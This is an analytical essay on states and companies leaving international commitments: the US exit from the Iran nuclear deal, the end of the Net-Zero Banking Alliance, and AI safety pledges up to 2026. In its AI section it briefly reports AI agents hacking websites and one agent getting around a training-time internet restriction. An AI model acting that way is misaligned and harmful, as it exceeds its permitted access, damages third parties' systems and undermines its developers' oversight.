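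The exit therefore led to the first loss of monitoring, and the second, larger loss followed the bombing. The exit's role in causing the bombing is less certain. A smaller and better-monitored programme would have given Israel and the United States less reason to attack, but both governments had distrusted Iran's intentions even when it was complying.

### Sanctions return, and then a war

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. The Council passed neither a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted nor a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deadline to April 2026. The sanctions returned on 27 September. China, Russia and Iran say this was invalid because the three European governments had stopped keeping their own commitments.

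The United States had tried to use the same rule, snapback, in August 2020. In its submission to the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a "non-binding political arrangement" and still had a fixed right to snapback under the resolution. The remaining members of the deal rejected this argument, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act. Trump's withdrawal had put in doubt the US right to use the deal's strongest penalty, and in 2025 the Europeans had to impose it.

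The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon broke down over control of the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

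On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran. The next day the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep its most enriched uranium, but it had no inspectors there to find out why. The State Department was offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. At the start of December, Qatar was still trying to revive the talks.

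### Would the limits have lapsed anyway?

Most of the deal's nuclear restrictions were temporary, so defenders of the exit argue that leaving changed little in the long run, but the restrictions would have expired at different times. The cap on centrifuges would have ended around the start of 2026. The caps on enrichment and stockpiles, which Iran broke in 2019, would have lasted until about the start of 2031. All the 60 percent uranium that Iran had in June 2025 would have remained forbidden under the deal for more than another five years.

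Inspections would have continued after those caps expired. Iran had agreed to seek parliamentary ratification of the Additional Protocol by October 2023, and the Protocol has no expiry date. In the 2030s Iran could have legally built a large enrichment industry, which would have been dangerous, but inspectors would have had better access to it than they have had since 2021.

A better reply is that Iran chose how far to go. Exceeding a stockpile limit was a measured response to losing sanctions relief. Enriching uranium to 60 percent, for which Iran had no convincing civilian need, went much further, and Iran did it while an American president was trying to return to the deal. Iran probably would not have made these advances without the American exit, since it had kept to the main limits until then and for a year afterwards. But the exit explains Iran's early breaches better than it explains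 the size of the stockpile in 2025.

Trump also predicted that Iran's leaders would come to want "a new and lasting deal". More than eight years later, despite sanctions and two rounds of bombing, they had not signed one on the nuclear programme. Perhaps steadier pressure would have worked, but it would have been hard to sustain across several presidencies.

### One party's deal

On the day of the exit, the Republican Speaker of the House, Paul Ryan, criticised the "Obama-era Iran Deal" (White House, *What They Are Saying*, 2018). The Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, called the decision a "misguided and uninformed campaign promise" (*Pelosi Statement on President Trump's Decision to Terminate U.S. Participation*, 2018). American policy then changed with the party in power. The Trump administration claimed in 2020 that it had restored UN sanctions, and the Biden administration withdrew that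 claim in February 2021. In February 2025 Trump, back in office, told his diplomats to get the sanctions restored. The United States has moved in and out of the Paris climate agreement similarly.

The United States defected from the deal because Trump replaced Obama, not because either man changed his mind about it. The simple model of defection, in which one leader weighs this year's gain against later losses, therefore does not fit this case. Obama could not have prevented the defection, however much weight he gave to later losses.

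A foreign government can anticipate such a withdrawal. The deal's first ten years included three American presidential elections. If opponents of the deal have an even chance of winning each election, and always leave when they win, the chance that the deal survives all three is 12.5 percent. If support from both parties cuts the risk of withdrawal to 10 percent per election, the chance of survival is about 73 percent. In the first case, promised sanctions relief is worth much less to Iran, and to any company thinking of building a factory there. A government facing that risk will ask for its benefits early and avoid concessions it cannot reverse.

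Iran's demand in Vienna for a guarantee fits this reasoning. By November 2026, Iran also doubted that a US president would keep promises during his own term. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement and asked what the point of a deal was "if it is violated two months later", according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*.

Making the deal a treaty would have given Iran only limited legal protection, because presidents can leave treaties too. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty would have mattered more politically, since Republican senators who had voted for the deal would have found it awkward to welcome the withdrawal. But the deal didn't have two-thirds support in 2015, so Obama's realistic choice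 was between a deal that only one party supported and no deal.

### A defection, but for whose sake?

The United States restored sanctions while the IAEA was reporting Iranian compliance, so this was a defection in the sense used here, even if the deal was not legally binding. The country depended on the deal less than Germany depended on foreign credit in 1931, but the deal provided inspections and limits on Iran's nuclear program that the United States could not easily obtain alone. It also had other options within the rules. Trump was already using one by refusing to certify the deal while his diplomats negotiated with the Europeans, and he could have imposed sanctions over missiles without leaving. His cabinet had warned him in 2017, and European allies made a last attempt to dissuade him just before the announcement, as Finnegan (2018) reported in *Trump announces US withdrawing from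 Iran nuclear deal*.

The evidence on the fourth test, domestic motive, is stronger than for Greece but weaker than for Brüning, whose cabinet minutes survive. Bannon's appeal to the campaign promise is known only from people who spoke to reporters, and Trump certified Iran's compliance that same day anyway. Trump had also long disliked the deal on its merits. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections of November 2026, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump acknowledged that the war had raised prices but said he would "do it again". That sounds like conviction, and he would probably have opposed the deal even with no votes to gain.

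Trump's promise to his supporters may still have affected how he left. He could have kept pressing for longer limits from inside the deal, but after October 2017 that would have meant repeatedly renewing the waivers for an agreement he had called an embarrassment. Leaving did him little harm at home in 2018, because the United States hardly traded with Iran. In Germany in 1931, by contrast, investors were already withdrawing their money when the chancellor spoke.

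## Banks, 2021–2025: the end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Companies also join international arrangements that later cause them trouble at home. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to cut the greenhouse-gas emissions their lending supported. The alliance grew from 43 banks to more than 140 in under three years. It then lost its six largest American members in 32 days and closed in October 2025.

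### What the banks promised

The UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), a partnership between the UN and financial firms, worked with a banking taskforce convened by the Prince of Wales to launch the alliance on 21 April 2021. The alliance was part of a coalition for the whole financial industry that Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy, launched the same day.

A bank emits little itself, but it lends to power stations, steelworks and oil companies, and the alliance attributed a share of those customers' emissions to the bank. Members promised to bring these "financed emissions" to net zero by 2050, on a path consistent with 1.5°C of warming. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, members had 18 months to set 2030 targets for their most polluting lines of business. Within 36 months they had to set targets for all or most of nine sectors, including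 coal, oil and gas, steel and agriculture. They also had to publish their progress every year.

The alliance's obligations were weak. A bank could depart from the target-setting guidelines if it explained why, and in signing the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), members said they expected governments to keep their own climate promises. Under the alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023), the worst penalty for a bank that fell short was removal from the list of members. A bank had to give a week's notice to leave.

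The alliance grew from 53 members with $37 trillion in assets in July 2021 (UNEP FI, 2021) to 143 members with $74 trillion in March 2024 (BusinessLIVE, *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines*, 2024).

Members gained mostly in reputation. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, 2024) found that a climate commitment raised a bank's ESG rating, a score some investors use to judge environmental, social and governance performance. The largest banks, and those that lent most to polluting industries, were the most likely to commit. Members also received technical guidance and could vote on the rules.

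### Boycott and antitrust

Republican officials in the United States attacked the alliance on two grounds. The first was that its members were boycotting oil and gas companies, a practice that Texas law penalised. In October 2023 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, put several members under review. A bank that failed could lose the right to underwrite bonds (buy new ones and resell them to investors) for the state and its local governments. Texas was the country's biggest market for such bonds, according to The Bond Buyer's *Texas launches new review of big banks over energy policies*.

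The second ground was antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on whom they will serve. Ten banks may each decide to stop lending to coal mines, but if they agree to do it together, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The alliance's rules therefore left every decision to the individual bank and barred members from coordinating their conduct. This made the alliance easier to defend in court but ruled out the binding joint limits that might have changed lending. Any group of competitors that promises restraint, including AI developers, has the same difficulty.

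Threats of lawsuits had already driven many insurers out of a similar group in 2023. In November 2024 Republican state attorneys general sued BlackRock, State Street and another large asset manager, and cited their membership of net-zero groups as evidence that they had colluded against coal. In December the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused financial climate alliances of creating "a climate cartel", according to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Completes Wall Street's Retreat From Key Climate Alliance*.

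### Who left, and when

The last column shows whether press reports named the bank as a subject of Paxton's 2023 review.

| Exit | Bank | Under review in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs | No |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo | Yes |
| End of December 2024 | Citigroup | No |
| End of December 2024 | Bank of America | Yes |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Yes |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase | Yes |
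| January 2025 | RBC | Yes |
| January 2025 | TD, Scotiabank, BMO, CIBC, National Bank | No |
| 2025, after the first Canadian exits | SMFG, Nomura, MUFG, Norinchukin, Mizuho | No |
| July 2025 | HSBC | No |
| Summer 2025 | Barclays | Yes |
| Summer 2025 | UBS | No |

After JPMorgan left, the alliance had three small American members and about 80 European ones, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down* reports that all six big Canadian banks left in January. HSBC's exit was particularly embarrassing because its chief executive had said at the 2021 launch that "we want to set that standard for the banking industry".

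On 27 August 2025 the alliance paused its work and asked its members whether it should stop being a membership body. They agreed that it should, and it closed on 3 October. Its guidance on setting targets remains public.

### Testing the explanations

Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley gave no reason for leaving the alliance, and JPMorgan said only that it would "continue to work independently". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the American banks wanted to protect themselves from political pressure as Donald Trump returned to office.

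Fear of litigation is a plausible reason for the banks' departure, but the antitrust threat was not new, and the banks had stayed in 2023, when many insurers left. In November 2024, states sued large asset managers, and Trump won the election, which meant an administration hostile to such alliances would control federal enforcement. Goldman left within weeks of both events, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

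The dates fit a wish for favour with the new government a little better than a fear of lawsuits. All six American banks left between the election and the inauguration on 20 January. Leaving does not cancel liability for past conduct, so a bank worried only about lawsuits had no special reason to leave by then.

Loss of government clients explains some exits. Paxton ended his 14-month review of Wells Fargo on the day it left (The Bond Buyer's *Wells Fargo sheds Texas Net-Zero Banking Alliance review*). Bank of America and Morgan Stanley left within two weeks and JPMorgan a few days later, and Paxton said he would close their reviews too (Texas Attorney General's *Following Attorney General Ken Paxton's Urging, All US-Based Major Banks Withdraw*). But Goldman, the first to leave, was not named in the review, and Barclays, which was named, stayed until the summer. There is little sign that the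 banks had lost oil and gas clients because of their membership. JPMorgan was a member throughout 2024 and arranged more oil, gas and coal deals that year than any other bank.

Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) cited a person familiar with Goldman's thinking, who said the bank left mainly because of mandatory reporting rules, especially the European Union's. If those rules had been the main cause of the wider exodus, European banks should have left first, but most were still members in January 2025. A heavier workload may also have contributed, because members had voted in March 2024 to extend their targets to capital-markets business, such as helping companies issue shares and bonds, which is a large part of what Wall Street banks do. However, Bank of America and Citigroup sat on the steering group that drafted the extension.

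The order in which the banks left suggests that they were responding to pressure from Republican officials, who could threaten lawsuits and withhold public business. Critics had doubted for years that the pledges had ever changed lending. That doubt helps to explain why the banks gave up the pledges so easily, but not why they left when they did.

### Why one exit leads to another

Each departure also made it harder for the remaining banks to stay. Suppose six banks belong to a group and value membership at 9, 11, 14, 18, 25 and 50. Politicians' attacks on the group do its members 50 units of harm in total, shared equally. Each bank bears about 8.3, which is less than membership is worth to any of them, so all six stay.

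Now an election raises the total pressure to 60, or 10 per bank. Only the bank that values membership at 9 wants to leave. Once it does, the other five bear 12 each, so the bank that values membership at 11 leaves too. The remaining four then bear 15 each, and the bank that values it at 14 leaves. The pressure on each remaining bank rises to 20, then 30, then 60, and the last three leave one by one. A 20 percent increase in pressure empties the group, although the other five banks would have stayed if the first had.

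The figures are invented, and six banks reacting separately to the same election would also have left close together. But the mechanism is realistic, because a bank that has been cleared can bid for Texas bond business while its rivals are still under review, and the last big American member would have attracted most of the political attention.

States that leave an agreement usually face more resistance than the banks did. Investors withdrew money from Germany in 1931, and Iran responded to the American exit from the nuclear deal by enriching more uranium. The banks had no treaty partner that could retaliate. The alliance's strongest sanction was to remove a bank's name from its list, which a departing bank wanted anyway. The week's notice was too short for other members to offer concessions or for the political mood to change. The government most able to punish the American banks wanted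 them to leave.

### Looser rules

The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that it drafted the March 2024 guidelines as a compromise, hoping to prevent departures. No big Wall Street bank left for almost nine months, though most of that period came before the US presidential election.

In April 2025 the alliance went much further, as members replaced the requirement to align with 1.5°C with a goal of well below 2°C, while "striving" for 1.5°C. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* found that the old guidelines said banks "shall" set a 2050 target, while the new ones said they "should". More than 80 percent of members voted, and 90 percent of the votes were in favour. The chair, Shargiil Bashir of First Abu Dhabi Bank, told Furness, a Reuters reporter, that technology and government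 policy had moved more slowly than the banks expected in 2021. The alliance also hoped to attract banks from countries that were not aiming for 1.5°C.

There is no sign that the rule change slowed the exits. HSBC left about three months later, followed by Barclays and UBS, and within six months the alliance had closed. Triodos Bank, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left over the change itself because it thought the new rules were too weak.

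Looser rules might have kept a bank that found the targets too demanding, but they did not address Paxton's objection to banks belonging to the alliance at all. They also made membership weaker proof of a bank's commitment, so the benefit of staying fell while the political risk remained. The alliance might have collapsed sooner with strict rules, but the American banks left during a strategic review that was already considering changes, without waiting for its result.

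### Did members lend differently?

The best evidence comes from *Business as Usual*, which uses official credit records from 19 European countries to compare changes in lending by banks that had made a commitment with changes at banks that had not. This comparison matters because a committed bank may lend less to coal companies simply because coal is declining, in which case other banks will cut back too. In the January 2024 version, committed banks reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but the change in their lending was no different from the change at other banks.

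In the April version, Sastry and colleagues found that net-zero banks neither cut the supply of credit to targeted sectors nor increased their financing of renewable energy projects. The banks' borrowers were no more likely than others to set climate targets or reduce their verified emissions. The researchers say their estimates rule out even moderate effects. The study covers only lending in Europe, where regulators were already pushing all banks in the same direction, and only the first few years of pledges that ran to 2030 and 2050. Even so, the findings make it hard to argue that membership had had much effect by the time the American banks left.

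*Walking the Talk?* (2025), a study of 33 low- and middle-income countries, is more favourable. It surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit and matched their banks with 4,719 firms. Banks that had signed any international climate initiative had greener lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. Greener banks may be more willing to sign, so this is weaker evidence that the pledge itself changed anything.

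Banks' total financing of fossil fuels rose after 2021, according to Bloomberg's data. A 2026 report by campaign groups put the 2025 total at $906 billion, 8 percent more than the year before, according to Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026). The groups say that the alliance's collapse freed banks to weaken their policies further. JPMorgan and Goldman, for example, replaced their bans on financing certain coal and Arctic projects with case-by-case checks. The groups may be right about the policies, but if membership hardly affected lending, the alliance's end is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

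### Exit at little cost

The banks' departures fit the definition of exit better than defection, because the rules let any member leave. Some then kept their promises for a time. Morgan Stanley said it would keep reporting progress towards its 2030 targets. Wells Fargo, RBC and Scotiabank later withdrew their targets for particular sectors, according to a 2026 London School of Economics assessment described in Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges*. For those three, leaving the alliance looks more like the first step in abandoning the commitment.

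The exits do not meet the test of dependence, because a large bank did not need the alliance to borrow, lend or find customers, and could keep using its guidance after leaving. A higher ESG rating was worth something, but probably less than access to the Texas bond market. The exits therefore hardly raise the puzzle that Germany did in 1931.

Under the alliance's rules, the banks could explain a missed target or vote for easier ones, and three of the American banks sat on the steering group. None of this would have satisfied officials who wanted them out. The banks also had reason to know what their departure might do, since members had left the insurers' group en masse the year before and the alliance had been openly worried about losing its own.

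The evidence of a domestic motive is circumstantial but fairly strong. The accounts of the banks' reasoning come from unnamed sources, but Paxton published both his threat and the reward for leaving, and four of the six American banks received that reward.

Republicans accused the alliance of depriving oil and gas companies of finance, while campaigners criticized it for allowing that finance to continue. The lending data support the campaigners. European banks scored best in the LSE assessment, partly because EU law requires them to disclose the emissions they finance, an obligation that, unlike alliance membership, they cannot leave with a week's notice.

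## AI safety arrangements, 2024–2026: pledges by governments and companies

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many promises to keep powerful AI models safe. Like the banks' climate pledges, nearly all are voluntary, and some are so vague that nobody could prove a breach. Several widely criticised retreats were not defections in the sense used here, because a government that declines to sign a statement has not broken a promise, and a company that rewrites its own safety policy is changing a promise it made alone.

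### What there is to defect from

| Arrangement | Who made it | What they promised | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To cooperate on AI risks | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | To publish limits on risk, and to stop if safeguards cannot keep a model within them | Bad publicity |
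| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | To share research and testing | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments | To promote open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | To assess risks, secure models and report serious incidents | Losing a simple way to show compliance with EU law |
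| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | To talk, and to communicate about incidents | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | To set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Bad publicity |

The declarations require the least. At Bletchley Park in England, governments including those of the United States and China warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they promised only to work together on the problem. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, has an AI treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Private companies build nearly all of the leading models. The United States signed the treaty in autumn 2024 but sought exemptions for these companies, according to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

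The safety institutes are government bodies that test models and study their risks. After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Neither country left the network, and Kraus reports that several institutes were still testing models together in 2025. But the American institute's new task could bring it into conflict with other members whose governments wanted to regulate American companies.

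The arrangement between the United States and China is newer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In September Xi came to Washington, and the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Because neither government accepted any limit on the AI it builds, almost the only way for either to break the arrangement is to stop taking part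 in the talks.

A government can back away from international arrangements without announcing it. President Biden had discussed AI with Xi several times, agreed with him to limit its role in nuclear decisions, and sent senior officials to talks in Geneva. These efforts seemed to lapse, or at least to lose priority, under Trump in 2025.

Companies made their most demanding promise in Seoul. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The first 16 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

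The EU code of practice is the only company arrangement in the table backed by a law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and signing the code is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's refusal was not a defection. Meta also gained less by refusing than the banks gained by leaving their alliance, because the Act applies to it anyway.

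At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

China and India were among the governments that signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused.

Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons in a speech at the summit. He said restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and he criticised "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted international rules that would foster the technology, and he attacked the EU's laws on data protection and online services. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national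 security.

Refusing to sign had domestic political benefits for the Trump administration. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused a nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". American technology companies also wanted relief from foreign regulators, and Trump had called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". By refusing, the administration could please both groups while giving up almost nothing. But no internal record shows that it reasoned this way, and a government that sincerely believed regulation would hold back a valuable industry would also have refused.

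The administration's defenders can fairly say that the United States gave up very little by not signing. The statement created no obligations, and it also disappointed many people who worried about AI risks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Kraus makes the stronger criticism, which is that governments that neglect cooperation now may have to respond to an AI emergency in a hurry, without the institutions or trust they need. On that view, Vance's speech probably did more harm than the refusal to sign, much as the tone of Roosevelt's 1933 message to London did more harm than his refusal.

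The United States was only partly responsible for the retreat. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the Act "could kill" Mistral if compliance cost too much. All this happened a year before Trump's election. Britain delayed its own AI legislation and published a plan for AI's economic opportunities. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Some of them may have been trying to avoid a quarrel with Trump, but they also hoped companies at home would profit from AI.

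In Paris, the United States refused to join an arrangement rather than defecting from one. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden, and neglecting that declaration's promise to cooperate is arguably a small defection, though the promise was so general that signatories could interpret it almost as they liked.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said it would instead publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

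Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the technology arrives at about the same time, but less careful companies have more influence over how it is built. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that shows restraint alone gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by carrying on like the others. Anthropic also argued that it could do more for safety research by staying among the leaders.

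The new policy also suited Anthropic's business. The company was earning more than $333 million a month by mid-2025, according to Kraus, and a long pause would have sent customers to its rivals. By September 2026 it was preparing to go public. Its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Investors would presumably pay less for a company that had promised to stop work under conditions it could not control. Without board minutes, outsiders cannot tell how much these commercial considerations mattered. Anthropic is less likely to have been seeking official favour, or at least did not win it, since by September Trump's supporters treated Amodei as a bogeyman.

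The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The main problem is that the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise to pause when rivals are close behind and pausing is hard. That is when a pledge matters most, since a company with a long lead can stop for a few months and lose little. The condition also works badly if every developer adopts it, because at most one company can have a significant lead. At most one would then pause, and in a close race none would.

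In April 2025, before Anthropic made its safeguards depend on its rivals, OpenAI wrote into its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each such clause makes it a little harder for the next company to keep an unconditional promise, just as each big bank that left the banks' alliance made it harder for the others to stay.

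The best defence of Anthropic is that it changed the pledge openly. If it had come to believe that a pause would do no good, saying so in February was better than abandoning the pledge without warning once a dangerous model was ready. Outsiders could also learn more from published risk reports than from an untested pledge. Still, Anthropic could have published the reports and kept the pledge. It could also have promised to pause whenever its main rivals did, a condition that all of them could meet at once.

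Of the three decisions examined here, Anthropic's revision of its policy comes closest to defection. The policy bound only Anthropic, which had always reserved the right to amend it, and no other company had given anything up in exchange. In the Seoul commitments, however, Anthropic had promised other companies and several governments that it would not develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. A policy of continuing development when rivals are close is hard to reconcile with that promise, although a breach would be hard to prove because Anthropic sets the thresholds itself.

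### The White House and the calls for pacing

By September 2026 the companies had a new reason to worry about speed. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops new models, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The news agency ANI reported that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg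 of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Trump rejected the idea within days. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even with Xi's. His stated reason was that international regulation could hold the United States back in its race with China.

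On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promised four things:

- to monitor its models during training and deployment, among other things to make sure that they do not hack into systems;
- to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
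- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- to put a committee of independent directors in charge of overseeing the results.

The one-page document creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord includes a weaker version of his proposal for outside evaluators, in which an auditor may visit occasionally rather than work inside the company. None of the four promises limits how fast anyone may develop new models or sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, so in that respect the companies promised less in Washington than they had in Seoul.

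Trump's domestic gain is hard to identify. Basu writes that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The industry had also influenced his policy before. In May 2026 Politico published a draft order that gave the government 90 days to review powerful new models. Trump delayed signing after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) relies on one consultant, Craig McDonogh, for its account of the delay, so it is weak evidence about the motive. The draft and the signed order do confirm the cut from 90 days to 30.

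By September, however, the industry was divided, and the heads of two leading companies were asking for a slower pace. Voters did not clearly want a faster pace either. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties showed opposition to unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had also opposed AI regulation since returning to office, when he had no election of his own to win. He would probably have taken the same view with no votes at stake, which suggests that he acted from conviction at least as much as from political calculation.

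Supporters of the decision argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. They can also argue that leading companies have a commercial interest in slowing everyone else, which is a reason to be careful with proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks said that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord also allows for later legislation.

The main weakness of this case is that the companies would run the same antitrust risk as the banks if they coordinated their pace. Only the government can remove that risk, by granting an exemption or imposing a common rule. So when the White House rejected a slowdown, it made it harder for the companies to arrange one themselves.

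This too was a refusal to join an arrangement, or more exactly to create one. No regime limited the speed of AI development in September 2026, so there was none to defect from.

### Pauses that nobody had promised

Several companies paused work in 2026, which shows that competition does not make restraint impossible. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

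OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

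These decisions slowed the companies down in a fast-moving market, and none of the arrangements in the table forced the companies to make them. They count against the claim that no developer can stop while its rivals continue. They also suggest that a company's written policy may be a poor guide to its conduct, since Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its pledge.

But the pauses followed actual incidents. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and investigations, so it may stop out of self-interest. Pausing before any accident, because a test suggests that a model might be dangerous, requires more restraint, and OpenAI's record on early warnings is less encouraging. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the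 hacking began. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run, so the delay does not seem to have hurt it much.

The endorsements of Amodei's essay are weaker evidence, because the endorsers risked little by agreeing in public that everyone should slow down when the government had ruled out a slowdown. The promise to admit outside evaluators was more specific, and the companies can keep it without waiting for anyone else.

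### Shenzhen and the first deadlines

On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration, part of an American initiative called Pax Silica, is mainly about supply chains. The signatories want to rely less on unreliable suppliers and protect the technology and infrastructure that advanced AI needs. They also agreed to set up working groups on subjects including AI adoption and security. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the US State Department said that no nation could secure the foundations of the new era alone. So the Trump administration is willing to make international agreements on AI when they strengthen American industry. Britain signed the declaration despite having stayed out of the Paris statement.

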